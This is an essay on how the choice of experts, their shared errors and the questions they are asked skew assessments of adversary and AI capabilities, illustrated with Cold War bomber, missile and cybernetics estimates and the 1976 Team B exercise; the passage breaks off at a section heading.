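# Stacked Expert Panels and Overconfident Assessments of Adversary and AI Capabilities

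## How the choice of experts can settle an assessment

A capability assessment is a judgment of what an adversary or a technical system can do, such as how many bombers a rival air force can put in the air, how accurate its missiles are, or whether an AI model can find and exploit a software flaw without help. Capability differs from intention, which is what the adversary or system aims to do. Governments commission these assessments because they must decide on weapons, treaties and budgets before they can know the answer. In the United States, the most formal product is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), which records the intelligence agencies' agreed judgment on a question and any dissents. Presidents and legislatures also appoint outside commissions. AI developers assess their own models, and some give part of the work to a third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that tests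 the system.

Experts who assess a rival's weapons or an AI system's abilities seldom find out soon whether they were right. Rivals hide what they have and sometimes pretend to have more. A weapon can go unused in war for decades, and archives open late, if at all. An assessment can also make itself impossible to check, because a government that fears a missile may build a defence against it, leading the rival to abandon the missile. When an AI system fails a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the instructions and tools it needed to show it.

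This matters for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. American weather forecasters learn within a day whether it rained, and their stated chances of rain are close to the observed frequencies. An analyst of a secret missile programme may find out only a handful of times in a career whether a judgement was right. With so little feedback, there is little to correct overconfidence, which means giving probabilities closer to 0 or 1, or ranges narrower, than one's record justifies. The official who appoints a panel also can't weight experts by their record when they have none, and falls back on reputation and known views.

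### The same evidence, two verdicts

Suppose a government wants to know whether a rival has a working long-range missile. A year of satellite photographs of the likely test sites shows no sign of one. Everyone agrees that this result is three times as likely if the missile does not exist as if it does.

What an expert should conclude depends on the prior, the probability a person gives a claim before seeing the evidence under review. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, is simplest in odds:

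odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

An alarmed panel starts with an 80% probability that the missile exists, or odds of 4 to 1. The blank photographs divide those odds by three, leaving 4 to 3, or 57%. A doubtful panel starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the same photographs reduce them to 1 to 12, or 8%.

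Both panels were honest, and both revised their estimates in the same direction by the same factor. The alarmed panel still reports that the missile probably exists, although all the evidence it reviewed counted against it, while the doubtful panel reports that it very probably does not. A minister who acts on anything above even odds would build the defence after hearing the alarmed panel and cancel it after hearing the doubtful one, so whoever chose the panel decided the policy. A panel is stacked when all its members come from one side of a dispute, whether or not the organisers say so. They did say so in 1976, when an outside "Team B" reviewed the evidence on Soviet forces.

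More evidence would shrink the disagreement. After four independent findings of the same strength, the alarmed panel's estimate would be about 5% and the doubtful panel's 0.3%, a difference no minister would care about. But this assumes the findings are independent. Forty photographs of one test site, all taken by a satellite whose schedule the rival knows, are closer to one finding than to forty.

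The panels may also disagree about the figure of three. An expert who believes that the rival conceals its tests very well expects blank photographs whether or not it has a missile. If she puts the chance of a blank at 90% with a missile and 100% without one, a blank photograph lowers her estimate that the missile exists only from 80% to 78%. She may be right about the concealment, but a panel made up entirely of people who agree with her will lower its estimate only slightly with each blank photograph. The choice of members therefore affects how a panel reads the evidence as well as where it starts.

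An expert who starts at 80% may be drawing on twenty years of studying the rival's engineers rather than on prejudice. Every panel has priors, and a mixed panel that starts at 50% and ends at 25% is also a choice. Disclosing the panel's prior therefore looks more useful than searching for neutral people. A reader who sees only "57%" takes it for the weight of the evidence. If the panel reports that it began at 80% and came down to 57%, the reader can tell which way the evidence pointed and substitute their own prior.

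### How many opinions a panel contains

People usually defend a panel's assessment by saying that several experts agreed. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes.

Averaging helps because individual errors cancel. Let *n* experts make errors with the same variance *s*², and let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two of them. The variance of their average is then *s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. An average of *m* fully independent experts would have variance *s*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

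*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If the experts' errors are uncorrelated (*r* = 0), ten experts count as ten independent ones. At *r* = 0.6, they count as 10/6.4, or about 1.6. Recruiting more hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*. Even a hundred experts count as fewer than 1.7 at that correlation, so two independent experts would give a more precise average. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived the general result that a set of dependent sources carries the information of a smaller number of independent ones.

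The figure of 0.6 matches the average correlation between managers' sales forecasts in research cited by INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine. That is only a rough guide to *r*, since it concerns forecasts rather than errors, and two good forecasters agree partly because both are close to the truth. Dependence looks weaker in expert panels whose questions were later answered. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, found only modest dependence between experts in how close their median forecasts came to the outcome. He also found that the errors have very fat tails, meaning that enormous misses occur far more often than a bell curve would predict. An average of such errors settles down slowly or not at all.

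Researchers can measure shared errors more cleanly in language models that grade answers, because they can check every verdict against a reference answer. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and scored them against the majority view of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

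Experts with different employers can still make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading models from three competing companies on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the effective number of independent judges was only 1.4. Adding five weaker models to a bank of six leading ones doubled the effective number, from 1.9 to 3.8. Even so, a majority vote of the three strong models was right more often than one of the mixed eleven (93.3% against 91.5%). The effective number measures redundancy, and Hossain and colleagues warn against using it to predict accuracy.

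*Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, models the correlation between judges as a function of five factors. Three describe the judges, namely how they differentiate between pieces of evidence, how they weight them and how reliably they apply those weights. The other two are the number of pieces of evidence and the correlation among them, which was central to the results. Members of a politically balanced panel can therefore still make the same mistakes if they all read the same few reports and those reports repeat one another.

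Shared nationality can have a similar effect. Mirror-imaging means wrongly assuming that an adversary reasons as one's own side does, and hawks and doves from the same country can both make this mistake. Several familiar remedies are meant to lower *r*. In competitive analysis, a second team judges the same evidence independently of the first. A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against the prevailing view, whatever they believe. A red team attacks a plan, a judgment or a system to find its faults.

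### Discussion among the like-minded

The analysis so far has left out discussion among the experts. Experts on real panels do talk to each other, and when people who already lean one way do this, they tend to move further in that direction. Psychologists call this group polarisation.

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, tested this directly on sixty-three citizens of Colorado. They recruited people from Boulder, a liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a conservative one, and checked that participants fitted their city's reputation. Each person first wrote down an anonymous opinion on global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Small groups, usually of six people from the same city, discussed the questions and tried to agree, then everyone recorded an anonymous opinion again. The Boulder residents had become more liberal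 on all three issues and those from Colorado Springs more conservative. Opinions within the groups had also become more similar. Because the final answers were private, a wish to please the group in public cannot fully explain these changes.

A study of sixty-three people discussing politics is weak evidence of how missile engineers behave, but there is a larger literature that covers questions of fact. *Polarization*, Chicago Booth's extract from Sunstein and Hastie's book *Wiser* (2015), describes groups that rate the likelihood of an event from zero to eight. A group whose median member starts at six usually ends at seven, and one whose median member starts at three usually ends at two. The starting median explained why American subjects in early experiments took more risk after discussion, while Taiwanese subjects became more cautious on many of the same questions. Before the Taiwanese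 results, experimenters had thought that discussion simply made people bolder.

American federal appeals judges, who sit in panels of three, show a related pattern. Republican and Democratic appointees both vote in a more partisan way when their two colleagues were appointed by their own party than when at least one was not. According to the Chicago Booth extract, in many areas of law the party that appointed the other two judges predicts a judge's vote better than the party that appointed that judge.

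Sunstein and Hastie give most weight to the arguments that group members hear. In a group that leans one way, most of the available arguments favour that side, so each member hears new reasons for what they already believed and few against it. Members also adjust what they say to keep the others' good opinion. Finally, agreement raises confidence, which removes the doubt that had kept people moderate.

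Other experiments had more encouraging results. In *The wisdom of partisan crowds*, Becker, Porter and Centola (2019) studied whether exchanging information within one-party networks makes factual beliefs worse. Beliefs became more accurate and less polarised, according to George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think*, though Becker cautioned that the participants had a motive to be accurate. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 subjects in all. Whether influence helped or hurt depended on the combination of how the starting estimates were distributed and how far a few members dominated the exchange. Organised deliberation among randomly chosen citizens, with balanced briefings and moderators, also tends to produce little polarisation.

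These findings are compatible, because discussion that amplifies a group's initial lean brings the group closer to the truth when the lean is correct and further away when it is mistaken. The accuracy of a one-sided panel therefore depends on its starting lean, and when the capability is hidden, years pass before anyone can check whether that lean was correct. Discussion also makes unanimity weaker evidence, because members who have talked for a month no longer reach their judgments independently. An organiser can at least collect each member's estimate in private before the first meeting, which takes almost no effort and records how far apart the members were at the start.

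### Inflation, and ruling out the plausible

A panel can overstate what a rival or an AI system can do, or it can rule out a capability that was plausible. Overstating a capability wastes money and may provoke the arms race the panel warned of. If the panel wrongly rules one out, the government doesn't prepare for it and learns of the mistake when the capability appears.

Comparing such failures requires a way to score probabilities. The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better, and forecasters minimize their expected score by stating the probabilities they believe.

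| Stated probability that the capability exists | Loss if it exists | Loss if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.01 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 1.6 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 4.6 |

Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster who says 1% rather than 20% loses about 0.21 less each time the capability turns out to be absent and 3.0 more each time it turns out to exist. One such miss cancels the gain from fourteen correct dismissals, so saying 1% scores better on average only if such capabilities exist less than about 7% of the time. A forecaster who says zero and is wrong suffers an infinite loss. That penalty is harsh but logical, because under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero.

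The penalty for overconfidence depends on the score used. The Brier score, a common alternative to the logarithmic score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the capability exists, a forecast of 1% loses 0.98 and one of 20% loses 0.64, a much milder penalty for near-certainty than the logarithmic score gives. Under either score, it takes a run of forecasts to show which panel is better calibrated, because a single outcome can favor either one. If the missile exists, the alarmed panel at 57% loses 0.56 on the logarithmic score and the doubtful panel at 8% loses just over 2.5. If there is no missile, the doubtful panel scores much better.

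The table is symmetrical, so a panel that gives 99% to a capability that turns out to be absent also receives a penalty of 4.6. Any case for erring towards alarm has to rest on the consequences, which should be recorded separately from the probability. A country may sensibly prepare for a threat it rates at 10% because defeat would be ruinous, but raising the 10% to 60% to get the preparations funded gives later readers a false estimate.

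Experts who rule something out also tend to stop looking for evidence that could prove them wrong. Hammitt and Shlyakhter link overconfidence, including the neglect of potential surprise, to underestimating the value of further information. A panel that puts the chance of a missile at 1% sees no reason to pay for another satellite pass, so the evidence that might have corrected its estimate is never collected.

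### Selection, question and interest

Besides stacking a panel, a commissioner can shape the answer by choosing the question, even when the panel is impeccable. An analyst might think a rival will probably have about 100 missiles in five years, with a one-in-twenty chance of 300 or more. She would answer 100 to a minister who wants the most likely number, and 300 to one who wants a worst-case estimate, which is a judgment of the most an adversary might do rather than what it will probably do. Both answers are honest, but the 300 does harm when someone later quotes it without the question.

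Accounting questions that seem neutral have the same weakness. Whether one country outspends another on defence can depend on whose prices the analyst uses, since a large conscript army looks expensive if its soldiers are valued at a rich country's wages and cheap if they are valued at their own country's wages. This is the index-number problem, in which a comparison of two totals changes with the prices or weights used.

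Assessors can also be biased by what they stand to gain. An air force that wants bombers gains from an estimate that the enemy has a large bomber fleet, and an AI developer with a release date gains from a finding that its model is safe. In practice, this bias is hard to distinguish from the effect of choosing experts for their views. If a prosecutor's expert rates an offender as dangerous, the prosecutor may have hired someone who rates everybody that way, or the expert may have begun to favor the client after taking the job.

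The experiment in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* separates the effect of being hired by one side from the effect of being chosen for one's views. The researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files on two widely used risk scales, and deceived some into thinking they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. No lawyer had picked any of them for their views, and their only stake was a fee from the client they believed they had. Those who thought they worked for the prosecution still tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they worked for the defence, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gap of that size puts the average prosecution-side expert above about 80% of those on the defence side.

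## Estimates of Soviet bombers, missiles and computing, 1955 to 1963

In the 1950s the American armed services supplied most of the intelligence about the Soviet forces they wanted weapons to counter. The Army, Navy and Air Force each had primary responsibility for studying their Soviet counterparts, and the CIA modified their contributions when it drafted the National Intelligence Estimates. *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a chapter Garthoff wrote for the CIA, compares those estimates with the forces the Soviet Union actually had. The agencies greatly overestimated the number of bombers and missiles that could reach the United States. Over much the same years, they underestimated by half or more the number of those meant for Europe and other regions near the Soviet border.

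### The bomber gap

Between 1955 and 1957 the agencies projected a Soviet force of 700 to 800 heavy bombers, which caused a public outcry over a "bomber gap" in Moscow's favour. The Soviet Union never had more than 150, plus 50 that it used as tankers to refuel other aircraft in flight. In 1954 the agencies had also forecast 850 tankers by 1959, although the Soviet Air Force had never practised aerial refuelling, and it eventually acquired about 70.

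The CIA had at first accepted the Air Force's projections. Its analysts then studied Soviet aircraft factories, using U-2 spy plane photographs and other technical intelligence, and by 1958 they had reduced their estimate of the gap. Garthoff blames the original error on thin information and mistaken assumptions about what Soviet planners would think they needed. The clearest example is the assumption that Moscow would spend heavily on tankers, as Washington would have done, because Soviet bombers had trouble reaching America and returning. This mirror-imaging also helps explain why the agencies underestimated Soviet medium bombers, which could already reach Europe. They expected the number to level off at about 700 by 1958, but Garthoff counts more than twice that many by 1960.

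### The Gaither committee

A missile gap was opening as the bomber gap closed, and an outside panel had already warned of the danger. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the panel's origins, the National Security Council, where the president and his senior officials discuss defence, ordered several studies in April 1957 on how a federal shelter programme would fit with other civil defence proposals. One study went to a committee under H. Rowan Gaither, chairman of the board of the Ford Foundation. The committee continued without him after he fell ill. A November 1957 news report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, lists members including the industrialist Robert Sprague, the former deputy defence secretary William Foster, and Lieutenant General James Doolittle, who chaired the government's aeronautics committee. More than ninety people took part, including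 advisers and staff.

The committee soon widened its assignment. Sprague recalled in an interview for the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (1986) that the members agreed to consider active as well as passive ways of protecting the population. The eleven-member steering committee and some colleagues then flew to Omaha to find out how vulnerable the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the American nuclear bomber force, was to attack. The committee presented its report on 7 November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. According to Snead's *The Gaither Committee, Eisenhower, and the Cold War* (1998), the report stressed both that civil defence was weak and that American nuclear forces were vulnerable to a Soviet attack. The report's missile estimates later proved exaggerated.

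The posts the committee's members had held don't show whether it was stacked, because they don't reveal what the members believed about Soviet missiles. The question the committee was asked may explain more. People asked how to survive an attack will study the worst attack they can imagine, which is a reasonable way to design defences but a poor way to estimate how many missiles a rival will build. An essay in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, calls the committee the epitome of worst-case planning.

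### The missile forecasts

The agencies' early estimates were nearly right. From October 1954 to March 1957, they expected the first operational Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in 1960 or 1961, and the first few entered service in 1961. Then the Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October. In the CIA's December 1957 estimate, analysts moved the date up to between mid-1958 and mid-1959, when they expected up to ten prototypes. They thought the Soviet Union could probably have 100 ICBMs about a year after those first prototypes and 500 two or at most three years after them.

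Those larger figures described how many missiles Soviet industry could build, not how many Moscow would build. Garthoff treats them as estimates of 100 missiles by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961. The actual number in 1961 was four. The successful flights in 1957 were dramatic evidence that the missile worked, but they revealed little about how many the Soviet government would order.

The agencies lowered their forecasts several times over the next four years. The table gives the number of launchers they expected. The 1960 figures come from the State Department's editions of *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* and *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, and from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The 1961 figures come from the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) and the State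 Department's edition of *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The actual numbers come from Garthoff.

| Date of estimate | 1961: Army and Navy | 1961: main or CIA figure | 1961: Air Force | Mid-1963: main or CIA figure | Mid-1963: Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | 50 | 150 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
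| June 1961 | a few at most | 50–100 | at least 120 | 150–300 | about 550 |
| September 1961 | no separate figure | 10–25 | about 50 | 75–125 | about 250 |
| Actual | | 4 | | 209 once deployment levelled off, 1963–65 | |

The board that approved these estimates was not stacked. It included the Air Force, which saw a Soviet drive for superiority, and the Army and Navy, which doubted it. Yet in February 1960 all the members agreed that more than 200 launchers were unlikely, and even their lowest figure, 140, was 35 times the actual number. A government that used the range of their views to measure its uncertainty would have been badly misled.

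The agencies were all so wrong because they had little to count and largely reported what they already believed. In the February 1960 estimate, the drafters called their judgment of Soviet goals the critical feature, and they based that judgment partly on how many missiles Moscow would need to destroy various American targets. In August they repeated the calculation for SAC's bases and found that the result depended too much on the assumptions to be reliable. They could not identify a single operational launch site, so they drew up three illustrative building programmes, and each agency chose the one it thought closest to the truth. The CIA's director chose the programme with 400 launchers by mid-1963, the Air Force the one with 700, and the Army and Navy the one with 200. State Department intelligence placed itself between the CIA and the Air Force.

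The agencies also disagreed about what the lack of evidence meant. In a footnote to the August 1960 estimate, the Army's intelligence chief objected that much of the direct evidence was negative and that setting it aside as insufficient led to unrealistic overestimates. In June 1961, the Air Force's intelligence chief cited extreme Soviet secrecy and the large areas that nobody had photographed as grounds for believing that the Soviet Union had at least 120 launchers. This is the same kind of dispute as the one over blank photographs in the earlier missile example. According to Garthoff, the CIA, Army and Navy took a pause in Soviet missile tests in 1958 and 1959 as a sign of technical trouble, while the Air Force took it as a sign that the missile worked and that the Soviet Union was already deploying it.

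The compromise figure of June 1961 depended on a guess about how many Soviet launch sites the analysts had missed. They thought they had reasonably good evidence for two to four groups of sites, but estimated that 10 to 15 existed. The midpoints of those ranges imply that they believed they had found about one group in four. The Army and Navy called the same evidence tenuous, while the Air Force thought it was good enough to support all 10 to 15.

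### The services' interests

The Air Force repeatedly dissented from the estimates because it saw a greater threat, in Soviet aims as well as numbers. When the other agencies concluded in February 1960 that Soviet forces served chiefly to deter attack, its intelligence chief replied that they were as likely to be meant for "outright military conquest as for any other purpose". Later that year he dissented five times from a single estimate and warned of a critical two years in which Moscow might sense an advantage and press it. The Cuban missile crisis came within that period, but in Garthoff's reading it arose from Soviet weakness, and Moscow backed down. Garthoff found versions of the Air Force's dissent in most estimates on the subject for the next thirty years.

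The Air Force stood to gain from high estimates of Soviet bombers and missiles, while its rivals for the budget stood to gain from low ones. The estimates followed those interests. In February 1960 the Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have 200 heavy bombers in mid-1963, while the board as a whole expected 130 and the Army 75. But this pattern doesn't show which estimates were wrong. The agencies' bomber counts appear to have included tankers, and if so, the Air Force's 200 matches the most the Soviet Union ever had. The Army and Navy came closest on missiles, but their low estimates could have come from good reasoning or merely from wanting a smaller Air Force.

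A dispute over manpower gives better evidence, because the CIA checked the services' figures. In January 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would cut his armed forces of 3,624,000 by a third. The American estimate of their size was 4,325,000. Some CIA analysts thought Khrushchev might be telling the truth, and the agency's director, Allen Dulles, ordered a special estimate. Each service submitted a figure for its Soviet counterpart, and the new figures added up to even more than the old ones. The CIA then pressed the services to justify their claims in detail, but in many cases they could not. The Air Force and Navy figures were greatly overstated, and all the services eventually agreed that Khrushchev's number was "substantially correct".

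Self-interest is one explanation. Garthoff offers a more innocent one, that the Air Force counted aircraft and the Navy counted ships, so neither knew much about the number of men. The record from earlier in the decade partly supports him. Soviet forces grew from under 4 million in 1948 to nearly 6 million in 1952–53, then shrank to about 4 million, while American estimates in the early and middle 1950s stayed between 4 and 4.5 million. Services that always exaggerated would not have missed well over a million enemy soldiers at the height of the Korean War. They seem to have kept using an old number, which was too low while Soviet forces were growing. In either case, making each service show how it reached its figure exposed the problem within months.

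### What the photographs changed

The missile gap had become a political issue by then, and John F. Kennedy had campaigned on it for the presidency. The gap ended in 1961. On 7 June the agencies estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 ICBM launchers. On 21 September they estimated 10 to 25 and attributed the "sharp downward revision" to new information. Censors have removed most of the description of that information from the declassified version, but Garthoff credits satellite photographs above all.

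The photographs helped partly because they covered enough ground for finding nothing to be informative. Analysts now had good coverage of more than half of the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be, and many of the places they had suspected turned out to be empty. Suppose ten finished launch complexes had existed, at independent locations. If the satellites covered a tenth of the likely territory, they would miss all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If they covered half of it, the probability would be 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Real sites are not scattered independently, but the difference is so large that the argument holds even with a good deal of clustering.

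The photographs also showed that the three complexes analysts had positively identified were all unfinished. The most advanced, at Yur'ya, northeast of Moscow, had eight launchers and must have been started in the autumn of 1959. Even a simple complex therefore took about two years to build, which limited how many could already be working. The launch pads also resembled one at the Soviet test range that seemed designed for a new, smaller missile, and about half of that year's test flights of new vehicles had failed. The analysts concluded that the Soviets had decided to deploy only a few of their bulky first missiles and wait for a better one.

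The same offices took part in both estimates, and the Army and Navy had been arguing for lower numbers for more than a year without persuading the rest. Even the Air Force cut its figure for mid-1961 from at least 120 to about 50. It still dissented, citing among other reasons Moscow's "current aggressive foreign policy", which it took as a sign of a substantial missile force. Photographs of launch sites could not refute this inference from intention to capability.

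Analysts could learn much less about the future from the photographs. The majority still believed that Moscow wanted several hundred launchers, and they were roughly right about this, since deployment levelled off at 209 before a larger build-up began later in the decade. The Air Force had predicted about 1,450 launchers for 1966, a number the Soviet Union reached in 1971. By the 1970s the strategist Albert Wohlstetter was accusing the agencies of underestimating Soviet missiles.

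### The missiles facing Europe

The agencies meanwhile underestimated how many launchers the Soviet Union would build for missiles that could reach Europe but not America. In 1960 they expected it to stop at 250, the number they thought it needed. In June 1961 they expected the number to level off at 275 to 300. The photographs that summer confirmed that about 250 to 300 were operational, and the agencies raised their forecast of the eventual total to 350 to 450. By July 1962 they could see that new sites were still going up, and they forecast 550 to 650. They did not predict the total correctly until March 1963, when about 600 launchers were finished and 75 more were under construction. They then forecast 700 to 750, and the force reached 709.

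The new evidence of 1961 had cut the count of existing ICBM launchers and confirmed the count of medium-range ones, but forecasts of medium-range launchers continued to fall short of what the Soviets built. Garthoff attributes this to mirror-imaging rather than missing information. American analysts cared most about weapons that could cross oceans and regarded Europe as "peripheral" to the nuclear balance, while Soviet leaders faced NATO armies and American nuclear bases nearby. As late as 1963, American analysts admitted in an estimate that they had difficulty understanding why Moscow gave these forces such priority, and suggested that Soviet strategic thinking lagged behind.

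The American assumption that an enemy would spend its money on weapons that could reach the United States can therefore explain why the agencies expected too many heavy bombers and tankers and too few medium-range weapons. A tendency to exaggerate every threat can't explain why they underestimated the medium-range weapons. Doves are as prone to mirror-imaging as hawks, so adding some to the board would not have fixed the estimates. A specialist in how Soviet planners saw their own borders might have helped more.

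### The alarm over Soviet cybernetics

Unlike missiles, Soviet computing had no launch sites that analysts could photograph. Cybernetics, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener proposed in 1948, is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In the Soviet Union, the field expanded after Stalin's death to cover nearly everything involving computers, and its advocates promised to run the whole economy through a national network of computer centres. The historian Slava Gerovitch argues in *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009) that CIA analysts mistook this enthusiasm for government policy. Soviet officials were sceptical of the plans, which threatened their power, and stalled them with repeated reviews.

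The CIA had set up a special branch to study Soviet cybernetics. On 15 October 1962 John Ford, who led its task force on the subject, briefed Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other senior officials at the defence secretary's house, until news of the missiles in Cuba interrupted him. Two days later he sent a written summary to Arthur Schlesinger, a special assistant to the president. He sent it as a private citizen because the CIA had no official position. On 20 October, during the missile crisis, Schlesinger warned Robert Kennedy that an "all-out Soviet commitment to cybernetics" would give the Soviet Union "a tremendous advantage". He wrote that it might have factories controlled by self-teaching computers by 1970, and that "we are finished" if America went on neglecting the field.

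President Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to set up a panel to compare the two countries' efforts. The biophysicist Walter Rosenblith chaired it. The other members Gerovitch lists are the physiologist William Ross Adey, the psychologist George Miller, the engineer John Pierce, the mathematician John Tukey, the computer scientists Peter Elias and Willis Ware, and the economists Leonid Hurwicz and Kenneth Arrow. They met several times in 1963, but the study ended after Kennedy's assassination and Wiesner's resignation. The artificial intelligence pioneer Herbert Simon, who was also involved, recalled in his memoirs that they had reported the CIA's document was "a fairy story".

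The panel was probably right, but it did not begin with an open mind. Wiesner regarded the idea of a "cybernetics gap" as "ridiculous in the extreme". In a letter of 1 November 1962, almost four weeks before the president asked for a panel, Arrow had dismissed Soviet mathematical planning as no more than the sum of what American corporations already did. If the panel had been wrong, critics would have had good grounds for calling it stacked. But as Simon pointed out, a finding that the threat was real would have brought his field all the money it could use. The computing experts' verdict is more credible because it went against their own interest, although the record of it rests largely on one participant's memory, decades later.

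The alarm continued after the panel's verdict. In February 1964 the CIA sent about a hundred officials a secret report on Soviet plans for a "Unified Information Net", and in another report that year its analysts suggested that Moscow had already chosen a site for the network's centre. In 1965 they expected regional computer centres to be linked by 1967, and in 1966 they identified 350 centres that might become nodes. Visitors to the Soviet Union could see evidence against these assessments. Wiesner toured the country in 1964 and could find only one modern automated factory, a champagne bottling plant. The Moscow institute responsible for the economic network got its first computer in 1967 and installed it in a local high school because the institute had no building of its own.

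## The Team B exercise of 1976

In 1976 the American government gave a group of outside critics its secret evidence on Soviet nuclear forces and asked them for a rival assessment. The group became known as Team B, and the intelligence agencies' own analysts as Team A. Few stacked panels have left such a full record. The organisers said openly that they had chosen critics, and the panel's report, an internal review of it and the summary of a Senate inquiry are now public.

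### The errors behind the exercise

After the missile gap, the agencies began to underestimate Soviet nuclear forces, although the public still remembered them for exaggerating. Albert Wohlstetter published evidence in 1974 that they had underestimated these forces persistently. Garthoff later compared their forecasts with what the Soviet Union built, and his figures for ICBMs support Wohlstetter.

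| Year of estimate | Forecast for | Launchers forecast | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 1969 | 400–700 | 858 |
| 1964 | 1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
| 1965 | 1970 | 500–800 | 1,371 |
| 1965 | 1975 | 500–1,000 | 1,601 |
| 1966 | 1976 | 800–1,200 | 1,601 |

The analysts' figures for the current year and the next few were mostly accurate. Their longer-range forecasts were wrong because they assumed that Moscow wanted "a satisfactory deterrent" and would stop building once it had one. Listening to the hawks would have helped only a little, because in 1964 even the Air Force expected 600 to 900 launchers in 1970, and the top of that range was a third too low.

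The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board took up the complaint. Its members were executives, retired officers and other public figures who reviewed the agencies' work for the White House. In August 1975 the chairman, Admiral George Anderson, proposed a "competitive analysis" in a letter to President Gerald Ford. The main official account of what followed is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). With the unanimous support of the agencies' chiefs, William Colby, the director of central intelligence, suggested that the board first examine an estimate the agencies were already writing. The board found weaknesses in it and repeated its proposal in April 1976. Colby's successor, George Bush, agreed, and by June he and the board had settled the ground rules.

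Richard Pipes, the Harvard historian of Russia, led the most disputed of the outside panels. In *Team B* (Pipes, 1986), he wrote that Colby, hoping to satisfy the critics, had also ordered an internal review of the agencies' record on Soviet air defence, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. The board's executive secretary, Lionel Olmer, remembered the review as about 75 pages long and so damning that Bush had no choice but to accept the experiment. Pipes's dates need care, since he has the board approaching President Nixon at the beginning of 1975, months after Nixon resigned.

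The three outside panels covered the same three subjects as that internal review. Pipes calls them the most controversial aspects of the Soviet effort. The organisers had picked the parts of the estimates where they already expected to find mistakes, so the exercise never tested the estimates as a whole.

### The members and their question

The name Team B has come to mean the panel on Soviet objectives, which Pipes led. He had four associates: the strategist William Van Cleave, Thomas Wolfe of the RAND Corporation, the retired Air Force general John Vogt, and Lieutenant General Daniel Graham, who had just left his post as director of the Defense Intelligence Agency. The panel's advisers were the former ambassador Foy Kohler, the former deputy defence secretary Paul Nitze, Ambassador Seymour Weiss, Major General Jasper Welch of the Air Force, and Paul Wolfowitz of the Arms Control and Disarmament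 Agency. Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) explains in its opening pages that the organisers deliberately selected people "known to take a more somber view of the Soviet strategic threat" than the agencies did.

Accounts differ on who chose the members, though neither account makes the panel more balanced. Pipes says that the CIA gave him a list made up mostly of officers and defence scientists. He says he took Vogt and Welch from it and proposed the other seven himself, because he wanted people who understood Soviet politics as well as missiles. By his account, the CIA approved them and turned down two more. But the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that members of the advisory board had taken an active part in choosing the panels. Pipes replied that he had never met any of the board members before he accepted the job.

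The panel's question, like its membership, favored a finding that the agencies had underestimated the Soviet threat. The panel had to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet objectives were more ambitious, and so more threatening, than the agencies believed. If so, it was to explain how the agencies had gone wrong. A capable advocate can make a good case for a claim that has only a 20% chance of being true, so a positive answer would not show that the claim was likely. Nobody asked the panel to consider whether Soviet objectives were less ambitious than the agencies thought. When Pipes asked officials whether he was to judge between competing views or to advocate one, they told him to argue as strongly as he could if he disagreed with the official estimate. A politically mixed panel with those instructions would also have looked for underestimates.

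Team B first met on 25 August 1976, and its members had twelve weeks, some of them less, to read the evidence and finish a draft. They admitted in their report that this was not enough time and that the work had suffered. According to Pipes, they also argued heatedly over the concluding part and for a while expected to write separate majority and minority statements. They eventually agreed on a single text, so readers could not tell which of the ten members had doubted which conclusions. The official estimates did show where the Air Force or the State Department had dissented.

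### Team B's case

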